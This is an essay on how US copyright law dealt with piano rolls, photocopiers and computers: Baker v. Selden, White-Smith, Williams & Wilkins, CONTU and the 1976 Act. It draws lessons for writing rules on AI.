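# How US lawmakers wrote copyright rules for photocopiers and software, and what the results suggest for AI rules

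## Copyright and machines that copy: the background

Copyright is an author's right to control the copying of a work, and certain other uses of it, for a limited time. In the United States the right exists only because Congress has enacted it. The Constitution lets Congress give authors exclusive rights in their "writings" to promote the progress of science, and Congress first did so in 1790. In 1955 Congress paid for a study of the 1909 copyright statute, beginning a general revision that took twenty-one years. The result was the Copyright Act of 1976 (the 1976 Act), which is still the basis of American copyright.

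While the long revision was still under way, photocopiers spread through libraries and offices, and computers began to store text. Lawmakers admitted that they could not tell how people would use either machine. They wrote some rules anyway, put others off, and gave the hardest questions to an advisory body, the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU). Its 1978 report led to a software amendment in 1980. People drafting rules for artificial intelligence are now in much the same position, and enough time has passed to check how the copyright decisions turned out.

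### What copyright gives an author

CONTU's *Final Report* summarizes the five exclusive rights that the 1976 Act gives a copyright owner: to make copies, to prepare derivative works such as translations and adaptations, to distribute copies to the public, and to perform or display certain works publicly. New machines keep raising problems for the first of these, the reproduction right. Anyone else who does one of these things without permission infringes the copyright, unless the statute makes an exception. Authors do not have to apply for protection, which starts when they write the work down or record it. For an individual author, it originally lasted for life plus fifty years, and Congress added twenty years in 1998.

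A "copy" is a material object in which a work is "fixed". Under the part of the definition that CONTU relied on, a work is fixed when the object is stable enough for someone to perceive, reproduce or communicate the work from it "for a period of more than transitory duration". Photocopied pages and magnetic tapes both easily qualify. The object does not have to be readable with the naked eye, though that question decided a Supreme Court case under the previous law.

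The House Committee on Patents wrote in *The House Report on the Copyright Act of 1909* (1909) that copyright exists chiefly for the public's benefit and only secondarily for the author's. Congress therefore had to estimate how much a new right would stimulate authors and how much harm the resulting monopoly would do. Both estimates are hard to make when the market barely exists.

The main safety valve is fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Judges developed it in the nineteenth century, and Congress wrote it into section 107 of the 1976 Act with four factors to consider:

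1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work (a novel gets stronger protection than a table of facts);
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was to the whole;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Federal courts decide fair use one dispute at a time. The factors carry no fixed weights, a jury may settle disputed facts, and no agency approves uses in advance. Someone who relies on fair use therefore acts first and gets a firm answer only if the owner sues. This makes the defence very adaptable, but stressful for a library or company that wants to know beforehand what it may do.

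### Selden's ledger

Copyright also protects only the way an author expresses something, so others are free to use the idea, method or system itself. This rule is called the idea-expression distinction, and the usual example is *Baker v. Selden* (1879), a dispute over a bookkeeping system.

Charles Selden was chief accountant to the treasurer of Hamilton County, Ohio. According to Oren Bracha's *Commentary on Baker v. Selden* (2008), standard double-entry practice required a clerk to record each transaction twice, once in a journal and once in a general ledger. Selden devised a "condensed" ledger whose columns showed a whole day's, week's or month's business on one page or two facing pages. He published six short books explaining it, with sample forms attached, and hoped to license the system to governments from the county level up to the US Treasury, but few wanted it. In 1867 W.C.M. Baker,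 the auditor of another Ohio county, brought out forms that did the same job with different columns and headings, and charged much less. By the autumn of 1871 Baker was dealing with more than forty counties. Selden had died that July, leaving debts and the copyrights. His widow, Elizabeth, sued Baker and won at trial in 1875.

The Supreme Court reversed. In his opinion, which WIPO (the World Intellectual Property Organization) reproduces in full, Justice Joseph Bradley distinguished a book from the art it teaches. An author who writes a treatise on medicines can stop others from reprinting the treatise but cannot stop them from mixing the medicines. A monopoly on the medicine requires a patent, which the Patent Office grants only after examining whether the invention is new. Because nobody examines a book for novelty, Bradley wrote, letting its author own the method as well would be "a surprise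 and a fraud upon the public."

Nobody could use Selden's system without ruling pages much as Selden had. Bradley accepted this and concluded that the public could use the ruled lines too. Where people cannot practise an art without the author's diagrams, or something like them, they may use the diagrams along with the art, but may not reprint them in a rival textbook. So Baker could sell ruled account books, but could not have republished Selden's explanatory essay.

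Bradley's reasoning left open whether patent law covered forms like Selden's, a question he said was not before the Court. Selden had applied for a patent and never got one, for reasons now unknown, and Baker's lawyers conceded in a late brief that such forms did not seem to fall within patent law either. The ledger may therefore have been free because neither statute covered it, and not because anyone had decided that accounting systems ought to be free. Bracha adds, following the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson, that the case concerned function more than abstract ideas. Congress excluded both from copyright in a single sentence of the 1976 Act, section 102(b), which covers ideas, procedures, processes, systems and methods of operation.

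CONTU later read the case narrowly to mean that a description of a system keeps its copyright, and that a person who only uses the system does not infringe. That reading works well for a ledger, but less well when the text is itself a working part of a machine. The Supreme Court considered such a text within thirty years of the decision.

### The piano roll

A player piano plays from a roll of perforated paper. As the paper passes over a bar, each hole lets air into a duct, and the air pressure sounds a note. An arranger could make a roll by working from the sheet music and marking where each hole should go. By 1902 Americans had some 70,000 to 75,000 player pianos, and manufacturers were making 1 million to 1.5 million rolls a year, according to the record in the U.S. Supreme Court's *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908). Composers had no legal claim to payment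 for the rolls. White-Smith, a music publisher, owned the copyright in two songs, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe", and Apollo sold rolls that played them.

White-Smith's lawyer argued that a composer's property lay in the order of the notes and that Apollo's own witnesses admitted copying that order. He also argued that the statute did not require that a person be able to read a copy unaided. Apollo's lawyers replied that copyright protected only what Congress had expressly covered. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's official report, they also cited *Baker v. Selden* to argue that something made to perform a mechanical function does not infringe.

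Apollo won. Justice William Day adopted an expert witness's definition of a copy of a musical composition as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation." Even people who made rolls for a living could not read them as music, so he held that a roll was a machine part and not a copy. Day had reasonable grounds. The statute of the time referred to depositing copies and forfeiting "every sheet", which fits little besides printed music. Earlier courts in America and England had ruled the same way, and Congress had since amended the law without objecting. Day conceded that roll makers were benefiting from music without paying for it, but left that to the legislature.

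Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted the result but disliked it. In a separate opinion, he argued that protection should cover any possible way of reproducing what the composer had invented. He thought anything that mechanically reproduced the same arrangement of sounds should count as a copy, and that if the statute was too narrow for that, Congress should broaden it unless some other policy weighed against doing so.

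One of the English judgments that Day quoted came from a piano-roll case reported in 1900. Lindley, the Master of the Rolls (a senior appeal judge), said that copying sheet music by print, by photography or by "some other method not yet invented" would infringe. Yet he ruled for the roll makers, because he had allowed for new ways of producing a page but still assumed that someone would need a page to play the music.

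### Two cents a roll

Committees of both houses of Congress had held hearings in 1906, where the composers John Philip Sousa and Victor Herbert complained that manufacturers were using their work for free. The committees then put the matter aside to wait for the Court's ruling, and resumed hearings a month after it.

By then the committees had learned that the Aeolian Company, a leading maker of rolls, was backing the argument that rolls infringed copyright. Aeolian had signed exclusive long-term contracts with music publishers and in return had agreed to take the White-Smith case to the Supreme Court, as a study in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960) explains. The House Committee on Patents counted more than eighty publishing houses under such contracts, for terms of at least thirty-five years. Had the Court ruled that rolls infringed, Aeolian would have held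 the roll rights to much of the country's popular music, and its competitors would have had little to sell. The same thing might happen if Congress simply gave composers the right that the Court had denied them.

The U.S. Congress's solution was a compulsory licence. Under the 1909 Act, a composer could refuse all mechanical reproduction. But once the composer allowed one manufacturer to record a piece, every other manufacturer could record it too by paying a royalty, which Congress set at "two cents on each such part manufactured". The rate was negotiated. Competing bills had proposed a tenth of the retail price, with royalty stamps pasted on each roll, or one cent for discs of up to eight inches. Songwriters and piano makers accepted a flat two cents, which was roughly 5 per cent of the manufacturer's price, but the record companies thought it was too much for cheap records.

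The compulsory licence was a clever answer to the problem of 1909 because it paid composers and denied Aeolian its monopoly. Its fixed rate aged badly, since it did not rise with prices and was still two cents when the Supreme Court quoted it in 1973. The licence itself proved durable, and Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018) looked back at its origins just as the House passed a bill to modernise it.

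### Recorded sound waits until 1971

Congress had reversed the result of White-Smith but kept its definition of a "copy." Composers now got paid for piano rolls and records, but a roll or record still did not count as a copy, so the performance on it had no federal copyright of its own.

In 1906 the Victor Talking Machine Company asked Congress to protect recordings. The 1908 ruling then spared manufacturers from paying composers. *Decision in Famous Copyright Suit* (1908), in The Talking Machine World, reported the ruling as very important to record makers. Record companies could hardly argue that a record was not a copy when composers wanted money, but was a protected work when someone pirated it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Pre-1972 Sound Recordings* (2011) says the companies apparently saw the inconsistency and dropped their request.

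The 1908 definition explains only part of the delay. The 1909 committee had written that it did not mean to give copyright to the recordings themselves, so the gap was partly deliberate. Between 1925 and 1951 members of Congress introduced more than thirty bills to close it, and all of them failed. Barbara Ringer, later head of the Copyright Office, studied those bills in 1957 and found almost no direct opposition to banning unauthorised duplication. Some opponents doubted that recordings were "writings" in the constitutional sense, but the dispute that kept the gap open was mostly about whether radio stations would have to pay.

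The lack of federal copyright for sound recordings did little damage for decades, because pressing counterfeit discs was expensive and state law gave some protection. Cheap tape recorders then made piracy affordable, and a 1971 House report put pirate sales above $100 million a year, against $300 million for legitimate tapes. That year Congress extended copyright to recordings made from 15 February 1972 onward. The amendment prohibited only duplication of the actual sounds, so an imitator could still hire a band and play the same arrangement. It was due to expire on 1 January 1975, by which time Congress expected to have finished its general revision of copyright law. The revision was still unfinished on the last day of 1974, when Congress removed the expiry date.

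Older recordings stayed under state law. Under the rules in 2011, a recording made in 1922 would have remained protected until 2067, while sheet music published that year had been in the public domain since the end of 1997. Congress replaced that arrangement in 2018. The readability test had also left people unsure, for nearly seventy years, whether putting a text into a computer was copying. GW Law's *Musical Works in Dispute* notes that the House report on the 1976 Act rejected the test.

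### Five ways to handle an unknown use

The 1971 amendment continued Congress's practice of extending copyright to one medium after another. The U.S. Supreme Court listed earlier additions in *Goldstein v. California* (1973), which upheld a California law against record piracy: prints in 1802, music in 1831, photographs in 1865, paintings and statues in 1870, and films in 1912. Each time, the industry or art already existed, so Congress could see what it was protecting. Lawmakers who cannot yet see how a technology will be used have roughly five options.

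- General words, or technology-neutral wording, name a function or an effect and no particular device, as the Constitution does with "writings", a term that courts stretched to cover photographs.
- A technology-specific rule fixes the treatment of one named device, format or threshold, such as two cents for each roll or disc.
- Leaving the matter to courts means letting judges draw the line as disputes arise, which is what CONTU advised for the boundary between a computer program and the process it carries out.
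- Postponement keeps the existing law in place until someone knows more, as the committees did while White-Smith was pending.
- A review clause obliges someone to re-examine the rule at set times, like the five-yearly study of library photocopying that CONTU discussed in its recommendations.

### The commission

Congress created CONTU on 31 December 1974 as part of a bargain to keep the issue of computers from blocking the general revision. The same act removed the expiry date on protection for sound recordings. CONTU had three years to study the use of copyrighted works in computer systems, their reproduction by machines such as photocopiers (except copying for face-to-face teaching), and the creation of new works with the help of such machines. President Ford appointed the members seven months late, and Congress later extended the term by seven months. Four members represented authors and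 other copyright owners, including the novelist John Hersey and executives from McGraw-Hill, Time and Ziff-Davis. Three librarians and the Harvard law professor Arthur Miller represented users. The four members for the public were Stanley Fuld, a retired judge, who chaired the commission; the copyright scholar Melville Nimmer; a former Register of Copyrights (the head of the Copyright Office); and the director of Consumers Union. The Librarian of Congress also had a vote, and the serving Register attended without one. None of the twelve appointees worked for a computer manufacturer or software company, so the commissioners began by asking people from the industry to explain what computers did.

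## Photocopying before Congress acted, 1935 to 1975

Research libraries were photographing pages for their readers long before anyone sold an office copier. By 1913 the Library of Congress had a photostat, a machine that photographed documents directly onto paper, and offered copies at "a reasonable rate". The 1909 Act made no exception for libraries, but copyright owners did not sue and Congress did not address the subject. Publishers and scholars eventually wrote their own rule.

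### The Gentlemen's Agreement

In 1935 the National Association of Book Publishers and the Joint Committee on Materials for Research, a body of two national scholarly councils, issued a statement on library copying that librarians came to call the Gentlemen's Agreement. The committee spoke for the humanities and social sciences, whose main research material is written texts, according to its *Manual on Methods of Reproducing Research Materials* (1936).

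A library could make a scholar one photographic copy of part of a book or periodical volume, instead of lending it or leaving him to copy it by hand, if he stated in writing that he wanted the copy for research. The library had to warn him about copyright and could not make a profit. It could not supply copies that took the place of buying the book, and it needed the copyright owner's permission to reproduce an out-of-print book.

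The signatories assumed that a photograph replaced hand copying, which scholars had always done freely. This was sensible while photographs were slow and expensive. Judge Nichols of the U.S. Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the federal government, recalled law practice in the 1930s and put the price of a photostat at about two dollars a page. Few people would pay that for pages they did not badly need, so the agreement did not need to limit the total amount of copying.

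It had no legal force, and apparently no journal publisher took part in it. But libraries treated it as their authority on fair use for more than thirty years, according to the Section 108 Study Group's *108 background paper*.

### The Xerox 914

Haloid Xerox announced its 914 copier on 16 September 1959, and the first commercial machines followed in March 1960, according to Tenner's *Celebrating 50 Years of the Xerox Machine*. The company's earlier Model A required a messy 39-step process. Smithsonian Magazine's *Watch the Original 1959 Ad for the First Office-Ready Xerox Machine* explains that ordinary office workers could operate the 914 and that it printed on plain paper. The 1959 advertisement showed a man copying a page from a book.

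Mehta (2010), in *The office copier turns 50!*, gives the Xerox 914's speed as seven copies a minute, but The Henry Ford museum's record of its own machine, *Xerox Photocopier Model 914, Introduced in 1959*, gives it as one copy every 26 seconds. The 914 weighed 650 pounds and came with a small fire extinguisher in case it overheated.

Instead of buying a 914 for $27,500, most customers could lease one for $95 a month, which covered the first 2,000 copies, and pay 4 cents for each copy after that. DiDIY's *Looking back*, an unsourced history, gives these prices and reports that the number of copies rose from 20 million a year in the mid-1950s to 14 billion in 1966. These totals should be treated as a rough indication of scale.

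The later lawsuit produced firmer evidence. In 1966 a federal handbook listed at least 202 copier models from some 37 suppliers and reported about 55,000 machines in government offices alone. In 1970 the library of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research organization, spent $86,000 on copying about 930,000 pages, or roughly 9 cents a page. Someone who would never have transcribed a ten-page article, or paid $20 for a photostat of it, could now get a copy for about a dollar, and at NIH the library paid for it.

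### The Register's proposal

Copyright Office staff were already working on the general revision of copyright law when the Xerox 914 appeared. In July 1961 the Register of Copyrights, Abraham Kaminstein, sent Congress a report proposing an explicit rule for libraries. CONTU later reprinted the passage in its history of the photocopying debate.

Kaminstein started from the principle that photocopying should not compete with the publisher's market. A library open to the public free of charge could supply one copy of one article from a periodical issue, or of a reasonable part of another work, to anyone who stated in writing that the copy was for his own research. It could copy an entire publication if the publisher had no copies to sell. A company that wanted several copies for its research staff would have to buy them or get permission, and Kaminstein thought blanket licences with royalties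 would suit such companies best.

A 1963 draft turned this into statutory language. It dropped the written statement and let a library copy a whole work after a "reasonable investigation" showed that the work was not readily available from "trade sources". Commenters asked what those phrases meant. The bigger problem was that both sides opposed the section. One side said it would legalize copying that was then illegal, and the other said it would ban copying that was then legal. Nobody could prove either side wrong, because no court had ruled on library photocopying.

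Kaminstein dropped the section. The 1964 bill had a fair use clause with examples and four factors, but the bill had no specific provision for libraries. The House Committee on the Judiciary's *Copyright Law Revision Part 5* prints the bill in full. Publishers disliked the clause's examples and educators disliked its qualifications, so the 1965 bill cut it to one sentence saying that fair use is not infringement.

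In his supplementary report of May 1965, Kaminstein defended the omission on both political and technological grounds. He argued that devices for copying images and sound, and for storing and retrieving information, were changing so fast that "any specific statutory provision would be likely to prove inadequate" before long, and perhaps unfair or dangerous. He preferred broad concepts that courts could adapt. He hoped educators and publishers would set up a clearinghouse to handle permissions for copying beyond short extracts.

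Witnesses from Xerox, the copier maker Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing, and the Baltimore medical publisher Williams & Wilkins testified at House hearings that summer. Dan Lacy of the American Book Publishers Council said that most library photocopying probably replaced note-taking or a loan rather than the purchase of a copy. He repeatedly qualified his account with "at present" and warned that the technology was still changing rapidly. A 1962 survey by the consultants George Fry & Associates had similarly found that copying was growing fast but was not yet doing significant damage to scientific publishers.

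In 1967 the House committee declined to write a specific library rule, said that library copying should depend on the facts of each case, and urged the parties to negotiate. The House passed the bill, but the Senate did not act on it.

### A publisher and two libraries

The officers of Williams & Wilkins, a family-owned publisher of 37 medical journals, noticed large-scale library copying in about 1962. William Passano, the chairman, told a Senate committee in 1967 that restricting copiers would be unrealistic and against the public interest, and asked for a simple royalty instead. The company proposed 2 cents a page to the National Library of Medicine (NLM), which happened to match the figure for the old piano-roll royalty.

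The NLM stopped copying the company's journals for about a month, then resumed and tracked its copying for 90 days. It found it would have owed between $250 and $300, which its director called a "surprisingly small sum". But he did not pay, and in February 1968 Williams & Wilkins sued the United States over seven articles, later adding an eighth. The company's lawyer, Alan Latman, had written the Copyright Office's study of fair use. The statute that allowed such suits let the company win money from the government but not an order to stop the copying.

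The two libraries copied on a large scale:

| | NIH library, 1970 | NLM, 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests filled by photocopy | 85,744 | about 120,000 |
| Pages | about 930,000 | about 1.2 million |
| Who received the copies | NIH staff | other libraries, government agencies, companies |
| Charge to the recipient | none | none |

In 1970 the NIH library spent about as much on photocopying as on buying journals. It subscribed to two copies of each of the four journals in the suit. About 12 per cent of the NLM's requests came from private or commercial organizations, especially drug companies. Both libraries normally limited each request to one copy of no more than about 50 pages. In 1957 the NLM's director complained that free copying had "developed beyond reasonable bounds", and since then the NLM had also refused to supply most outside libraries with recent articles from 104 widely held journals.

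James F. Davis, the trial commissioner who heard the evidence and recommended a decision to the judges, found for the publisher. He considered the one-copy limit illusory, because the NLM would copy the same article for a different library every day if asked. Since the copies were exact duplicates made for people who might otherwise subscribe, he thought it reasonable to infer that the publisher lost some revenue. He also described how losing subscribers could lead to more photocopying. Preparing a journal for print made up 50 to 65 per cent of its cost, and that expense stayed the same however many copies the publisher sold. Each lost subscriber therefore raised the cost per remaining copy, which would push up the price.

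### Four votes to three

On 27 November 1973 the Court of Claims rejected the commissioner's recommendation by four votes to three. The majority held that the copying was fair use. They said they relied on a combination of eight considerations, including the libraries' nonprofit purpose, their limits on copying, the long history of the practice and the laws of other countries. Three propositions were central to their reasoning.

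The first was that the publisher had not proved harm. Between 1959 and 1969, subscriptions to *Medicine* rose from about 2,800 to 5,400, and those to *Gastroenterology* from 4,100 to 7,000. The other two journals also grew. The company had never studied the effect of photocopying, and Passano relied on what he called "general business common sense". The majority thought that without photocopies researchers might take notes, wait for the library's copy or read less, none of which would earn the publisher anything. They also did not count unpaid royalties as a loss, since the publisher was entitled to royalties only if the copying was unfair.

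The majority were also convinced that medical research would suffer if the copying stopped, because publishers kept few back issues and authors ran out of reprints. Finally, they said that the real solution had to come from Congress, which could create a compulsory licence or a royalty system, whereas a court could only give "thumb's up or thumb's down". Until Congress acted, in their view, science should have the benefit of the doubt. They hoped their ruling would be only a "holding operation" and expressly declined to rule on computer print-outs.

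Chief Judge Cowen dissented, joined by Judge Kunzig, and adopted most of the commissioner's opinion. He wrote that giving ten copies to ten patrons hurt a publisher as much as giving ten copies to one. The company's share of the profit on each journal ran from under $1,000 to about $7,000 a year, so Cowen thought losing even a few subscribers could do serious damage. A company witness had testified that some journals had already failed, partly because of photocopying. The commissioner had also quoted Melville Nimmer, later a member of CONTU, who wrote that if courts excused private photocopying of whole works, "the day may not be far off when no one need purchase books".

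In a separate dissent, Nichols called the ruling "the Dred Scott decision of copyright law", a reference to the 1857 case that denied citizenship to Black Americans, and predicted that libraries would read it as permission for unlimited copying. He also objected that the majority had rewritten the commissioner's findings by deleting the inference that the publisher must have lost something and adding a statement that nobody had abused the libraries' limits. The majority had relied on a 1908 Library of Congress rule that allowed visitors to photograph "articles" under copyright. Nichols made the smaller but persuasive point that "articles" in that rule probably meant objects rather than written articles.

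The publisher appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, which split evenly on 25 February 1975, with Justice Harry Blackmun not taking part. Its decision in *Williams & Wilkins Co. v. United States* (1975) is a single sentence affirming the judgment. A tie leaves the lower court's result in place but sets no national precedent, so after seven years of litigation other libraries and publishers still had no authoritative answer.

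### Who should have to prove harm?

The majority had good reasons to ask for evidence. Owners can always claim that a new use reduces their sales, and if courts accept the claim on common sense alone, every new use becomes part of the owner's market by default. Williams & Wilkins had several years to survey its subscribers but did not. The one careful count, by the NLM, the country's main medical library, implies that the library would have paid the company a royalty of only $1,000 to $1,200 a year. The company's taxable income in 1968 was $451,000.

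But the evidence that the majority accepted in its place was weak. Rising subscriptions do not show that copying was harmless, because the market was expanding anyway. National spending on medical research rose from about $160 million in 1950 to $2.7 billion in 1970. The court needed to know how many subscriptions the journals would have sold without photocopying, and nobody had measured that. The majority noted that the company had grown faster than the scientific workforce, but that figure covered the whole business, of which the four journals were a small part. The figures also ended in 1969, and two of the four journals had lost a few subscribers that year.

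Some evidence suggested that copies did replace subscriptions. The Fry survey had found one university library whose copying service apparently let nearby corporate libraries keep their own subscriptions to a minimum. In April 1974, Shapiro reported in *Book Printers Denounce Libraries Copyright Plan* that Harvard, Yale, Columbia and the New York Public Library planned to buy fewer publications and share photocopies. The publishers' association protested, but the Court of Claims had ruled five months earlier.

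A more serious weakness is that the majority applied different standards to the two sides. It required the publisher to prove its loss, but judged the danger to medicine by assuming that the copying would stop. Nobody in the case had asked for the copying to stop, and the court had no power to order it. At NIH's costs, a royalty of 2 cents would have made each page about a fifth more expensive. The NIH librarian testified that paying royalties was a budget matter and had nothing to do with how the library served its readers. The majority had a reasonable concern that a ruling against the government would let publishers seek injunctions against other libraries. Nichols replied that judges may refuse an injunction when it would be unconscionable, and his argument on this point seems stronger.

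Requiring proof of harm is easiest to defend as a temporary rule while somebody collects the evidence. In 1973 the publisher had little chance of measuring any sales it had lost, and the libraries had no reason to try. Kaminstein and the House committee had left library photocopying to fair use, and so to the courts, and the court sent the question back to Congress. The ruling also gave libraries roughly what the 1961 proposal would have given them, so the publishers who fought that proposal gained little from the delay. Congress wrote a library rule, section 108, in the 1976 Act, and later courts were less lenient towards companies that copied journals for their own researchers.

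Williams & Wilkins stayed in business after losing the case. In 1998 the Dutch publisher Wolters Kluwer bought its parent company and merged the business into Lippincott Williams & Wilkins. All four journals are still published. The general collapse that the dissenters feared did not happen. At the time of the trial the NLM's printed index covered about 2,400 leading biomedical journals, and its online successor, MEDLINE, covers more than 5,000. The commissioner's prediction of a spiral of rising prices and cancelled subscriptions looks more accurate, because from the 1980s journal prices rose much faster than inflation and libraries cancelled many titles. But publishers were also merging and printing far more papers in those years, so photocopying may have had little to do with the price rises or cancellations.

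## How the 1976 Act dealt with uses Congress could not foresee

The House passed the revision bill in 1967, but the Senate did not pass a version until 1974, mainly because of a dispute over cable television. In the 1976 Act, Congress used all five ways of handling an unknown use, from general wording to a compulsory review. It sometimes applied different ones to different people using the same machine. For example, a teacher using a photocopier had to rely on fair use, while a librarian had a page of conditions to check.

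### "Now known or later developed"

The 1976 Act protects works fixed in any tangible medium "now known or later developed", if people can perceive the work directly or with a machine. Congress put the same five words into its definitions of a copy, a phonorecord (a disc or tape of sounds) and a device. The House Judiciary Committee wrote in its report on the bill that it wanted to end the "artificial and largely unjustifiable distinctions" between media that had followed from the 1908 piano-roll case. A song would now have the same protection on a punched roll, a magnetic tape or a medium not yet invented.

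The committee also had to decide which kinds of work copyright could cover. The 1909 Act had protected "all the writings of an author", which was almost the phrase used in the Constitution. If the two phrases meant the same thing, a court faced with a new kind of work had to either protect something Congress had never meant to protect or rule that the Constitution barred Congress from ever protecting it. Congress changed the phrase to "original works of authorship", using less than its full constitutional power so that it could extend protection later. The committee deliberately left the new phrase undefined, and the seven categories listed after it are only examples.

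The Copyright Office wanted authors' rights to be open-ended. In *Copyright Legislation and Technological Change* (1989), the law professor Jessica Litman quotes George Cary, the Deputy Register, who told Congress in 1965 that nobody could foresee how works would reach the public "10, 20, or 50 years from now". Cary said the bill would therefore pay authors for future uses as well as present ones, and would limit their rights only where someone had shown a need.

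Cary cited the jukebox as a warning. In 1909 Congress exempted coin-operated music machines because people thought playing songs in penny arcades helped sell sheet music. By 1976 jukebox operators were taking in as much as $500 million a year, according to their critics, and paid songwriters nothing for the performances. Opponents had been trying to repeal the exemption for more than fifty years, but the whole business had come to depend on it, so the House committee settled for a compulsory licence at $8 a machine per year.

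An exemption is hard to withdraw once an industry has grown up around it. A right that turns out to be too broad is no easier to withdraw, because its owners will defend it. Cary's argument addressed only the mistake of granting an exemption.

Congress has never had to amend the Act's general definition of a copy to cover compact discs or memory sticks. The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter (2026), told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that Congress had tried to "future-proof" the Act. Some questions are still unclear, such as whether an AI model that has memorized a work is itself a copy of it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) concludes that the answer depends on the model and the work.

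### Fair use and the Classroom Guidelines

Section 107, on fair use, is almost as general. The House committee wrote that it had "no disposition to freeze the doctrine in the statute", especially while technology was changing quickly. It thought situations varied too much for exact rules and courts had to be free to adapt the doctrine case by case. The section mentions copying "by any other means" only to make clear that fair use applies to photocopiers and tape recorders as much as to older methods.

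Teachers first asked for a broad exemption, then narrowed the request to limited photocopying after textbook publishers objected. The committee refused to write a specific exemption, but it accepted that teachers had a "need for greater certainty". In June 1975 Robert Kastenmeier, who chaired the House subcommittee, urged the two sides to negotiate an agreement. A coalition of educational organizations signed one with the Authors League and the Association of American Publishers in March 1976, and the committee printed it in its report. These Classroom Guidelines are not part of the statute, but the committee declared that copying within them was fair use.

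Under the guidelines, a teacher may make one copy of a chapter, an article or a short story for her own research or preparation. The limits are stricter when she hands out copies to a class. A complete article or story must have fewer than 2,500 words, and a complete poem fewer than 250. The copying must be the teacher's own idea, and she must have decided on it too late to expect a reply to a permission request before the lesson. She may hand out such copies at most nine times per course in a term, with further limits on how much she takes from one author or volume.

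If a teacher reads a 2,000-word magazine article on Sunday that suits Monday's lesson, under the guidelines she may copy it for every pupil. The guidelines don't cover using it again next term, presumably because by then she has had time to ask the publisher for permission.

The negotiators described these limits as "the minimum and not the maximum" of educational fair use, and said they might need to change. Two associations, representing university professors and law schools, still complained that the limits were too restrictive for university teaching. The committee replied that copying beyond the guidelines could also be fair. That was legally correct, but a cautious university will probably still treat the guidelines' numerical limits as the maximum.

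The committee also amended the rules on damages to give teachers and librarians who infringed innocently "broad insulation" from liability. This was sensible given how vague the rule was, since a teacher who could not know in advance whether a use was fair would at least not face ruin for a reasonable mistake. The parties could not agree on guidelines for taping broadcasts for use in class. The committee said that fair use had "some limited application" there and asked them to keep talking.

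### Section 108 and the sixth article

Congress wrote a detailed rule for libraries, though it had refused to write one for teachers. After the House declined to write a library exemption in 1967, library associations pressed the Senate for one. The Senate drafted it in 1969 and added more conditions in 1974. *Copyright, Compromise, and Legislative History* (Litman, 1987) quotes CONTU's vice-chairman, Melville Nimmer, who regretted that much of the new Act was "a body of detailed rules reminiscent of the Internal Revenue Code".

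Section 108 fits that description. A library first has to meet some general conditions:

- it makes the copy without any commercial purpose;
- its collection is open to the public or to outside researchers in the field;
- the copy carries a copyright notice.

A qualifying library can supply a reader with one article from a periodical issue, or a small part of another work, for private study. It can copy a whole work if no copy is available at a fair price. Most of these permissions exclude music, pictures and films.

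Some of the conditions also limited libraries to the copying methods of the 1970s, even though the same statute gave authors rights in every future medium. A library could preserve an unpublished manuscript only "in facsimile form". The House committee explained that this allowed photocopies and microfilm, but not "machine-readable" text for storage in an information system.

The biggest fight was over subsection (g), which denied the exemption to "systematic" copying. Libraries feared this would end their networks for sending each other photocopies. The House committee added a proviso allowing such arrangements unless a library received copies in "such aggregate quantities as to substitute for a subscription". The committee reasoned similarly that a drug company's library could make an occasional single copy for an employee, but could not deliberately use one subscription to supply the whole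 staff.

Nobody knew how many copies made an "aggregate quantity." In April 1976 CONTU, which had been meeting for only six months, offered to bring library, publisher and author organizations together, and it spent much of the summer doing so. The organizations agreed on guidelines the day the House passed the bill, and CONTU reprinted them in full.

Suppose a college library does not subscribe to a certain journal. Between January and September 1979, other libraries send it photocopies of five articles from that journal, all less than five years old. In October, a reader asks for a sixth article, published in 1977. Under the guidelines, six or more such copies in a calendar year count as a substitute for a subscription. The library has to declare that each request complies, and it cannot honestly do so for the sixth. It can pay the publisher for permission, borrow the issue, or wait until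 January, when the count restarts. It can also subscribe, because the guidelines let a subscriber treat a copy from another library as if it came from its own shelves.

If the sixth article had appeared in 1972, it would not have counted toward the limit, because the negotiators left the treatment of articles more than five years old to "future interpretation". If six readers had each wanted the same article, their requests would have used up the allowance. The limit is the same for a weekly magazine as for a quarterly journal, regardless of price. The guidelines contain no explanation of why the number is six.

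The House and Senate negotiators who settled the final bill included the guidelines in their report, but the Association of Research Libraries (ARL) points out that this did not make them law. ARL quotes the negotiators' warning that the guidelines dealt with "an evolving situation" and would need continuous adjustment. Libraries nevertheless adopted them as a working limit. Wake Forest School of Medicine still tells its readers that it must pay royalties on recent articles after the first five from a journal each year. In a 2020 paper for ARL, three copyright specialists at American universities urged libraries to move beyond the guidelines. NISO's *Revisiting CONTU Guidelines in 2020* (2020), which announced the paper, noted that CONTU had not anticipated how fast people would share articles over the web.

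### A report every five years

Along with the proviso, the House committee added a review clause, section 108(i). Every five years after the Act took effect, the Register had to report to Congress on how well section 108 was balancing "the rights of creators, and the needs of users", and to recommend any changes.

The clause specified who had to report, when, and on what question. But Congress had no duty to respond, and section 108 would stay in force if it did nothing. The evidence was also likely to be thin. The interlibrary guidelines required each library to record its requests, but to keep the records only until the end of the third full calendar year afterwards. By the start of 1983, when the first report was due, libraries could have thrown away their records for 1978 and 1979, the first two years under the new rule. Congress repealed the reporting requirement in 1992.

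In the bill, the House committee raised the old two-cent piano-roll royalty to 2¾ cents and had a new royalty commission review it in 1980 and every ten years after that. The commission could change the rate itself, whereas the Register could only advise.

### The freeze on computer uses

Congress wrote no new rule for computer uses. The House committee wrote that the problems were "not sufficiently developed for a definitive legislative solution". The original section 117 therefore left copyright owners' rights over those uses as they had been on the day before the Act took effect. This applied to the use of any work in a system that could store, process, retrieve or transfer information, but the Act's new rules governed whether a program itself could have a copyright.

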